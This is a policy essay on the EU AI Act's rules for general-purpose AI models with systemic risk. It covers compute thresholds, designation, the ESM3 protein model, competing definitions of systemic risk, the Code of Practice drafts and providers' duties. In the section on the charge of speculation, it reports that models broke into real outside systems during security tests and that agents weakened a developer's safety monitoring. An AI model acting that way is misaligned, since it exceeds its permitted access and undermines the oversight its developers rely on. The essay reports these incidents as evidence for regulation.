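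Few firms that modify a model will come close to using one third of its original training compute. A hospital that fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of medical text would use about 4.2 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the original compute. The threshold therefore spares thousands of small firms duties they could not meet. But the compute used for a modification is a poor measure of its danger. The Commission notes that people can more easily remove safeguards from a model with published weights. Someone who did this with a little fine-tuning would be far below one third, so the guidelines would not make them a provider. The duties would stay with the original developer, which can no longer control the copy.

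### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. If a company reserves chips in January for a run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations that ends in April, it probably has to notify the Commission in January rather than at release. If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model it was not notified about, it may designate the model on its own initiative.

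When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classed as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

### Whether high capability is enough

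The AI Act can be read as classing models by their capabilities alone or also by the risk they pose. Article 51 classes a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and does not mention any need to show danger. Article 52, however, lets the provider avoid this classification by showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite those capabilities. Article 3(65) also defines systemic risk partly by its large effect on the EU market or society, which a capable model might not have.

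The two articles fit together if capability determines a model's classification and the absence of risk is a defence that the provider has to prove. On this reading, compute is evidence of capability and capability is evidence of risk, so the Commission never needs to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is dangerous. The word "exceptionally" supports this reading, as does the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which describes the threshold as a sign that a model could significantly affect the EU market.

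Khutsishvili criticises the inference from capability to risk as "assumed rather than demonstrated". In her view, harm also depends on where people use a model and which institutions supervise it, so rules that treat risk as a property of the model will favour technical paperwork. Her criticism is fair for many harms to society. For example, a very capable model that only a few researchers can use is unlikely to distort an election. The inference is more reasonable for catastrophic misuse, which needs only one user.

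The provider has the burden of proof, which makes the defence very hard to use for rare harms, because testing alone cannot prove their absence. The provider would have to point to a feature of the model that excludes the danger, such as training data that contains no modern science. Placing the burden on the provider seems the right default, because the provider, not the Commission, has nearly all the evidence.

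### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the list, which covers the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

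The criterion of reach is the part of the final Act closest to Bommasani's proposal to sort models by their impact. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined it in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In its early 2025 answers, the Commission accepted that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through their reach or the software around them.

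A provider that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment from six months after it is made, but only with new, detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds its decision, the provider must wait at least another six months to ask again.

A provider does not have to notify the Commission about a model that has wide reach but no high-impact capabilities, so designation depends on the Commission noticing the model. If the model's weights are public, people may have copied them by the time the Commission decides.

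*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that a compute threshold can also miss small models built deeply into critical infrastructure and catch large ones that hardly anyone uses. For example, 60 electricity companies might use control software built on the same model, which took 10^24 operations to train. The model would have far fewer than 10,000 business users and might do poorly on general benchmarks, so the Commission would have little reason to designate it. The control software would probably be a high-risk system, and each software provider would have duties from December 2027. But each would examine only its own product, and nobody would have to assess what happens if the shared model fails at all 60 companies on the same day.

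### A protein model outside the definition

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of the information about a protein's amino acid chain, three-dimensional shape and biological function, and the model fills in the rest, which can help in developing medicines. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the two larger ones are available only through the company's service, which applies safety filters.

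Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the strictest duties should apply to ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from the first intention to the release of a pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They base this on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They also cite researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much danger in practice.

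ESM3 meets some of the Act's criteria and fails others:

| Test | ESM3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other firms can build it into products | Its predictions can feed into laboratory software | Met |
| At least a billion parameters and a large amount of data | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion parameters | Met |
| More than 10^23 operations | About 10^24 for the largest version | Doubtful for the two smaller ones |
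| Generates language, images or video | Generates protein sequences and structures | Not met |
| Wide range of distinct tasks | Many tasks, all within protein biology | Disputed |
| More than 10^25 operations | About 10^24 at most | Not met |
| Annex XIII criteria | Biological sequences are a listed type of input | Met, but they apply only to general-purpose AI models |

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, but the figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. The usual formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 operations for the larger version and only 6.5 × 10^21 for the smallest, about 15 times too few to reach 10^23. If so, the version that anyone can download fails the compute test as well as the language test.

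The main obstacle to classing the largest version as posing systemic risk is the requirement that a model be "general-purpose". One criterion in the Commission's guidelines is whether a model can "generate language", which is justified there by the ability to communicate and reason. Qureshi and colleagues conclude from this that the criterion refers to human language. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as out of scope. Annex XIII, however, mentions biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind, though the entry could refer to a general assistant that also accepts genetic data.

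Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, or it could revise its guidelines to include models that do many tasks within one science. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, although such controls would not affect misuse inside the EU.

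The Commission may have more room than they suggest, because its guidelines already allow that, in exceptional cases, a model can miss the criterion and still be general. But if the Commission counted protein design as a wide range of tasks, developers of weather and materials models could reasonably ask whether their models' tasks count too. Amending the Act would be slower but would fit the problem better, because the danger of a protein-design model does not depend on how general it is, as the drug-discovery model showed.

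### The case for a compute threshold

A provider knows a model's training compute before it can test the finished model, so an authority can start talking to the provider during development, before anyone can misuse the model or copy its weights.

Compute is also easy to check and hard to dispute. Two engineers with the same records of chips and running times should get nearly the same total, whereas two assessors can easily disagree about whether a harm is serious or moderate. Compute therefore leaves a provider much less room for risk hacking than an estimate of probability or severity does.

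Mistakes in the threshold can also be partly corrected. A provider can contest the classification of a model above it, and the Commission can designate models below it. Exceeding the threshold triggers an assessment rather than a ban, so compute does not need to measure danger precisely.

### Compute and capability drift apart

The main argument against the threshold is that companies can increasingly make a model more capable without much more training compute. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point to distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, and to fine-tuning and specialised small models. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave their project support or input. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds reasoning during use, where a model works through a problem at length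 before answering. This computation happens after training, so it doesn't count towards the 10^25 threshold, however much it improves the answers.

Progress in AI has not slowed as companies have turned to these methods. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the best score on its combined index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Growth sped up in April 2024, at about the time companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, though the timing does not prove the cause. Epoch estimates, according to Transformer, that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, but its researchers expected compute to grow again in the next generation.

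*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. It includes internal company figures of a kind rarely published. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

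These comparisons measure loss, not compute, and the companies used different data and test settings. The EU's compute total also includes reinforcement learning, so it counts the extra training behind the higher scores. But the figures show that measuring pretraining alone would rank models in the wrong order.

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. This is a stronger argument against a threshold of 10^26 than against the EU's threshold of 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law SB 53, but it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects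 the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient.

His expectation suggests that many Claude models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, where the EU's presumption applies. But if the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would be matched in early 2029 by one trained with fewer than 10^25, which the presumption would not cover.

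Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model with high-impact capabilities is classed as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, and its provider must notify the Commission. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. For an efficient model below that threshold, someone has to compare its capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and the Act does not specify which tests to use.

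### Changing the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and indicators. It can do this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Act as amended in July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

In February 2024, Friedl and Gil Gasiola expected fewer than a handful of models to exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. That could be a reason to raise the threshold, since 30 models can't all be among the most advanced, but at 10^26 the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

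Lowering the threshold to 10^24 floating-point operations would extend the presumption to models small enough to run on a good home computer, such as one with 12 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Many small companies would have to notify the Commission and then argue that their models were exceptions.

Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute thresholds altogether. Hacker and colleagues also object to the words "most advanced", because ordinary models can produce large-scale discrimination or false answers. Kaplan opposes relying on any single measure. He warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can create its own safety problems. He would combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI contributes to developing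 its successors. He would also place independent evaluators inside the companies.

Kaplan's measures are for pacing the development of AI, but tests of ability would also suit the Act, because the Commission can add benchmarks without a new law. The tests would work best alongside the compute threshold, which can trigger notification early, while tests can later catch efficient models that stay below it. The Commission would have to specify how providers run the tests, since a company could lower its model's score by giving it less time to reason or no access to tools. Without agreed benchmarks, the provider of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations has to decide for itself whether the model matches the most advanced ones, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it does not.

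## Which dangers count as systemic

Article 55 requires the provider of a model in the top class to assess and reduce the systemic risks the model poses. Which risks the provider must assess depends on what "systemic" means. A narrow definition covers disasters such as an epidemic or an attack on the power grid, while a wider one also includes discrimination, election interference and the failure of many institutions that rely on the same model.

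### From bank runs to AI

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Suppose a bank has assets worth €100 million, including a €10 million loan to a second bank, and owes €95 million to its depositors and lenders. If the second bank fails and repays nothing, the first has €90 million to cover €95 million of debts. It fails too, even if it never made a bad loan to an ordinary customer. Its lenders then face losses as well, and depositors who hear about it may withdraw their money from sound banks.

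In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker and colleagues trace the concept of systemic risk to research on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, is the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than just individual parts. After the 2008 financial crisis, the legal scholar Schwarcz put more weight on how one event causes successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

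The same crisis brought the term firmly into EU law. The 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system which could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

The AI Act kept the reference to the market and the idea that harm spreads, but it ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Financial supervisors look instead at the connections between institutions, and Hacker and colleagues object that the Act's approach contradicts decades of research on systemic risk. The objection matters mainly for its practical consequence, since legislators may define a term as they like. Under the AI Act, each provider has to examine its own model, whereas a bank supervisor would examine who has lent to whom.

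### The definition phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reproduces the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities on a par with those of the most advanced models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach so many people or because they cause, or can be expected to cause, harm in areas such as health, security and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the firms that build on it to the people who use their products.

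The phrase "specific to" causes most of the trouble. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings:

- **By category:** only the most advanced models pose this kind of danger at all. Almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **By level:** older models may pose the danger too, but it is significantly greater in the most advanced ones. Help with biological weapons qualifies if the newest models give an attacker much more of it.
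- **By presence:** the danger comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Writing text would be enough, so discrimination and invented facts would qualify.

They would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the reading based on capability level prevails. The Act links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which makes sense only if few models have such capabilities. On this reading, a danger that is equally severe in old and new models is not systemic, however severe it is.

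Defining systemic risk by level still leaves open whether to measure harm per person or in total. Suppose 100 employers screen applicants with an older model that wrongly rejects 3% of them, and 2,000 employers use a newer one that wrongly rejects 1%. If each employer has 1,000 applicants a year, the older model wrongly rejects 3,000 people and the newer one 20,000. The newer model is safer for each applicant but does almost seven times as much harm in total. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, which is a good reason to count the total.

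The reference to the EU market could limit the definition to economic harm. Hacker and colleagues reject that limit because EU law shapes the market and includes fundamental rights. The limit would make little difference in most cases because, as they point out, biased hiring software keeps employers from finding the best workers and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital. It would matter more for harms such as invasions of privacy, whose economic effects are hard to trace.

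The definition's wording about the value chain fits bias very well, because a biased model can pass its bias to every product built on it, but it fits a deliberately started epidemic less well. One person with a chatbot account would be enough to start one, and the virus would then spread from person to person rather than from firm to firm. A defender of the definition could reply that a model's ability to help start an epidemic also passes into every product built on it.

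| Danger | Specific to the most advanced models | Affects the EU market | Spreads along the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making a virus | Yes, if they help much more than older models | Yes | Doubtful, since one user is enough |
| Biased decisions in many products | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| One model failing at many institutions | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

None of these dangers passes all three tests easily. Recital 110 mentions concerns as varied as biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, privacy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. But a recital only helps to interpret the definition and cannot remove a condition from it.

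### Catastrophe from the most capable models

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, read the definition of systemic risk narrowly. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe the link to the most advanced capabilities as its core. They want the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to those capabilities. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

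There are good practical reasons to concentrate on the most advanced models. Their developers encounter dangerous abilities first, so no authority or competitor has experience with them. An epidemic also cannot be undone, whereas a court can at least compensate a job applicant who was unfairly rejected. These are reasons to put catastrophic risks on the list, but weaker reasons to leave other risks off it, because a company that can afford to test whether its model helps with biological weapons can also afford to test it for bias.

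The assumption about the number of providers is also doubtful. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, calls it a bad one and expects AI to become decentralised and use little energy. Bryson thinks the scale of the harm should matter, not the size of the provider, and that nobody should take on a project without the resources to cover its liabilities. This would be hard on small developers, but their models can do as much damage as a large company's.

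### Rights, democracy and equality

People who want a wider list start from the same definition, which includes fundamental rights as well as safety. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects to testing twice for advanced capabilities, once to classify the model and again for each risk. The digital-rights group argues that a model in the top class will probably become the basis of many products, so its scale alone amplifies existing harms. It adds that providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It would be odd to make them report such harms but not look for them beforehand.

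The group also answers people who insist on the strict reading by citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds for the newest models, this form of discrimination does grow with capability. Hacker and colleagues find the wider evidence mixed. Some studies report that larger models trained on human feedback show less open bias, while others find that implicit bias increases with size, for example in the Llama and GPT families.

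The drafters had a different reason for moving rights off the main list. They thought these risks were "better addressed" through other laws and the Act's rules for AI systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology replies that each of these leaves a gap:

- The rules for high-risk systems do not apply to a product outside the listed uses, even if it contains a systemic-risk model.
- Where they do apply, Article 9 leaves out risks that the product's provider cannot reduce, which may include a bias inside a rented model.
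- The application of data protection law to trained models depends on the individual case.
- The Digital Services Act covers a model's provider only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine.
- The Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online companies, does not require them to assess risks to rights.

The group's strongest point is about rented models. The maker of a CV-ranking tool may be unable to correct the model, and the model's provider may not have checked it. The group slightly overstates this gap, since the toolmaker can test the finished product and switch to another model. But leaving hundreds of customers to search for the same bias would be wasteful, and most of them cannot see the training data.

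One reason for the shorter list was to build on safety policies that AI companies already had. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission, all but one of those policies failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. The letter's signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society. An industry's existing practices are poor evidence of what the law requires, even if they are a convenient starting point for a code.

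### How the Code's list changed

The drafters published three drafts before the final text, and the main list became shorter. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarised the first draft. The second is available as the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Version | Main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the list |
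| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattack; CBRN; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattack; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Providers must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) did not change between the second and third drafts of the Code of Practice. For the second draft, the drafters also considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how to do so. Discrimination met these criteria, but the third draft listed it among the optional risks, which a provider would select only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities.

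This change caused the main dispute. In a letter, 5Rights Foundation complained that it made an investigation optional and that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had selected. The foundation added that members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act and a representative of the Spanish Council presidency had also protested. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that the press freedom organisation left the talks on 2 April 2025, complaining about the industry's influence and the lack of safeguards for the right to information.

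Under the final Code, providers must always assess four risks. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk that a model helps cause an attack or accident, including by making weapons much easier for a malicious person to obtain. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

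Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples given to them include discrimination, harm to privacy, democratic processes and the environment, the concentration of power, and sexual images made without consent. Providers then check each risk against the three conditions in the definition. They also consider whether the harm is fast, irreversible or likely to set off other harms, and whether a few people could cause it.

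This improves on the third draft because a provider can no longer skip the question. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomes the wider range of risks. But the provider still answers the question itself, and can easily dismiss bias if it finds that its model is no more biased than an older one. It cannot dismiss the four specified risks this way.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But he and several other members also accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing risk.

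The definition of manipulation remains vague. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) asked for the list to include concrete threats to elections, such as deepfake messages and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. The final definition replaced the second draft's mention of large-scale election interference with a general reference to democratic processes. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of the Code's signatories later discussed manipulation. Concrete examples would help providers, because it is far easier to test whether a model will write a false message about polling dates than whether it distorts beliefs.

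The list also applies only to models in the top class. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the protein-design model ESM3 probably falls outside the rules, even though CBRN risks are central to the Code.

### The charge of speculation

Unlike the rights groups, which wanted a longer list, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, wanted a shorter one. Its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025) accepted only cyberattack as a concrete risk with plausible scenarios that developers can measure. The company cited a study that found no immediate biological danger from current models, and it saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in online misinformation. It described loss of control as closer to "a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

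Hugging Face's complaint was partly about fairness. If scientists do not agree on how to measure a danger, a developer cannot prove that it has taken proper care. A rich company can still produce many tests that look relevant, but a small team that works in the open depends on methods other researchers accept. Hugging Face suggested moving the three disputed risks to the optional list until the next review, in about two years. It has an interest in lighter rules for open models, but the measurement problem is real, especially for manipulation.

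The company's judgement of loss of control looks worse after incidents disclosed in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Anthropic's models were connected to the internet because of a mistake by the testers, and neither company permanently lost control of a model. But models acted against the limits their developers had set, which is a warning sign a provider can look for. The incidents also support keeping cyber offence on the list.

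The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. The results of the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models roughly matched what Hugging Face expected, but newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held the participants back. If the EU had waited two years for scientists to agree, several generations of models would have come out in the meantime.

The Code invokes the precautionary principle when scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. This argument is stronger for irreversible harms than for reversible ones. It justifies assessing the risk of an epidemic on limited evidence, but it would not by itself justify assessing every way a chatbot might influence someone.

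### Failures that spread through shared models

A different kind of danger does not require a model to be especially capable. If many institutions rely on the same model, one fault can harm all of them at once, as a failed bank can harm its lenders. Hacker and colleagues build their own account of systemic risk on this idea. From definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they derive four criteria:

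- **Scale and scope:** the harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm:** the damage goes beyond the sum of the individual losses, as when people stop trusting courts or the news.
- **Irreversibility:** the damage may last a long time or be permanent.
- **Complexity:** the parts interact, so a failure can spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They then distinguish four levels at which such risks arise. At the single-model level, many products depend on one model, so its bias may appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the multi-model level, different models fail in the same way because developers trained them on similar data or gave them similar designs. Investment firms that use such models may all sell during the same scare and worsen a fall in prices.

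The model-platform level concerns AI inside a large online service whose users and algorithms spread its output. One example is the scandal over Grok's sexual images of real people, which spread on X. At the model-institution level, a public or financial body uses AI in its own decisions. For example, predictive policing software may send more officers to districts with many recorded arrests. The officers then make more arrests there, so the next prediction seems to confirm the last.

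The Grok scandal shows why the levels are useful. Image models well behind the frontier can make fake nude pictures, so this ability was hardly specific to the most advanced models. The harm was so large partly because the generator was built into a social network. In April 2025, less than a year before the scandal, the signatories of the 5Rights Foundation's letter had warned about downgrading this risk. On a strict reading of "specific", a provider could still have left the risk out.

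The incidents during security tests are relevant to these levels too. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems, which is modest evidence that models from different developers can fail in similar ways under similar conditions.

Hacker and colleagues give no thresholds for the four criteria, so two assessors could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a harm was systemic. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each describe systemic risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to choose among them. The levels are probably more useful than the criteria because they show where to look for failures that examining a single model would miss.

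### Three test cases

The framework's authors compare it with the AI Act and the Digital Services Act on three harms.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on a large scale | Covered | Covered, though the evidence on advanced models is mixed | Systemic |
| Hallucination, or confident false answers | Covered on very large platforms and search engines | Hardly covered | Systemic if false answers spread widely |
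| Climate and environmental effects | Arguably covered | Covered, in their view | Systemic |

The argument that discrimination is a systemic risk under the AI Act depends on how widely people use and trust the most advanced models. Under the four criteria, one biased answer is not a systemic risk, but bias repeated over millions of decisions is. It can shut a group out of jobs, housing and credit at the same time, and updating the model later does not make up for the years lost.

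Hallucination exposes the weakness in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most capable models. One study found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, and others found that larger and newer models make fewer errors. These figures describe old models, but the trend matters more here than the exact rates. Because the newest models hallucinate less, the risk is hard to describe as specific to them. One could argue that the newest models' mistakes are more dangerous because these models write more convincingly and attach plausible sources, so readers are more likely to act on what they say. The framework treats this as a narrow argument at best.

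Overreliance is also worth keeping in scope, because people may act on more errors from a strong model than from a weak one. If a weak model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong and its users check them all, nobody acts on a wrong answer. If a strong model gets 3 wrong and its users check nothing, they act on all three. A provider could measure this risk by testing how often people notice the errors, which a simple error count would not show.

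The case for counting environmental harm as systemic is less convincing. Advanced models use a great deal of energy and water, and reasoning models use more because they work through a problem at length. But this harm comes from running computers rather than from what a model can do, so a modest model with a billion users could consume more than an advanced one with few. The harm also doesn't spread from one product to the next. A duty to report energy use would address the problem more directly than an assessment designed for weapons and cyberattacks.

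### What the Digital Services Act does differently

The Digital Services Act lists four groups of systemic risk without defining the term. They are the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to minors, public health and well-being, including gender-based violence. Only very large platforms and search engines have to assess them.

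Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Under it, a platform keeps its duties when a rival becomes more advanced, and does not have to consider whether a harm affects the market. Both laws rest mainly on the same treaty article about the internal market, so that legal basis did not force legislators to include the market condition in the AI Act.

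The drawback of an open list is vagueness. Critics of the Digital Services Act complain that listing systemic risks without defining the term leaves its meaning to political pressure and to negotiation between regulators and platforms. A broad list of harms evidently does not guarantee a thorough assessment either. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites an early analysis which found that platforms had concentrated on harm from users' posts and neglected the design of their own services.

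Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a model is part of a very large platform that follows the Digital Services Act, authorities presume that its provider has met the corresponding AI duties, unless significant risks appear that the platform rules don't cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a company could examine the model and the platform in separate departments without anyone examining how they work together. Hacker and colleagues therefore want platforms to ask how AI changes their existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which dangers arise only from the combination.

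A further proposal would amend Article 3(65) so that the definition of systemic risk no longer depends on the most advanced models or on the EU market. Legislators would decide separately which providers have duties, for example by training compute, test results or company size, and would present this as a practical choice. A small model could pose a systemic risk under the definition and still be exempt because the burden on its developer would be too great.

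This change is a good idea because it would make the exemption visible. At present, a regulator who exempts a small developer also seems to say that its model is harmless. But the change alone would not protect anyone, since an exempt model would have no more duties than before. Without a condition about advanced capabilities, providers in the top class would also need another way to decide which of their many risks deserve the most work.

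### Disasters that build up slowly

A catastrophe could develop through steps that each seem tolerable, but the division between catastrophe and everyday harm rests on the assumption that a catastrophe is a single event. Suppose the electricity companies in a region let AI schedule maintenance, then let it detect faults, and later stop training staff to do either by hand. In the first year, a faulty update would cause them a few days of inconvenience. Ten years later, the same fault could leave the whole region without power or anyone who knew how to restore it.

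Small harms can also weaken institutions. If courts, newspapers and election authorities come to rely on unreliable models, people may have no source they trust in an emergency. This argument is a persuasive account of how small harms can weaken a society's ability to recover, but it is a weaker reason to impose duties on a particular provider, because no single model causes the decline and nobody can say which step made it dangerous. Under the Code, providers should consider whether one risk can set off others, but a company can hardly assess this if it doesn't know which other models its customers use.

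The second draft of the Code listed, among its additional risks, failures caused by "system-wide reliance on a small number of models". The final list of examples includes critical infrastructure but not shared reliance. Even if shared reliance were included, each provider would see only its own customers. In finance, the European Systemic Risk Board looks across institutions because no single bank can. An EU body could do the same for AI if it knew which models hospitals, banks and power companies depended on. The register that Bommasani proposed in 2023 would have supplied part of that information.

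## What providers of systemic-risk models must do, and what enforcement has shown

Without such a register, the AI Office depends on what each provider finds out about its own model. Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks from developing, selling or using it. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and they must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

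The article contains no instructions for meeting these obligations, but the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets out ten commitments for doing so. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

Suppose a provider has trained a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and wants to release it in the EU. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, so the provider must assess that risk.

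### Scenarios, tests and an estimate

The provider starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it manages systemic risks. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

Next, the provider writes scenarios of how the danger could lead to harm. It chooses how many to write and how detailed they are. In one obvious scenario, criminals use the model to break into hospital computers and demand a ransom. In another, an experienced group uses it to look for an unknown flaw in the control software of power stations. A provider could easily leave out a scenario in which the model attacks outside systems by itself while carrying out another task.

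The provider then gathers evidence. Some does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts. The rest comes from tests, such as simulated company networks for the model to break into, or studies that compare what people achieve with and without it. The tests must include open-ended exploration, in case the model does something nobody thought to test for. Testers must also try to get the model's best performance, because a model that fails with poor instructions or without the right tools may succeed for a patient attacker.

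The provider uses this evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Suppose 200 criminal groups attack hospitals each year and 5% of them, or ten, succeed without the model. If the provider expects the model to raise the success rate to 8%, there would be 16 successful attacks. If each one causes €5 million of harm, the model adds €30 million of expected harm a year. Safeguards that remove 90% of the model's help would reduce this to €3 million. The provider may also report its estimate in words, such as "moderate", but the AI Office would then have to work out the assumptions behind it.

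### Each company draws its own tiers

The provider must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The provider also describes the safeguards that each tier requires and forecasts when its models will reach the next tier.

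Tiers therefore return inside each company, but here the company decides where one ends and the next begins. The provider in the example might choose these:

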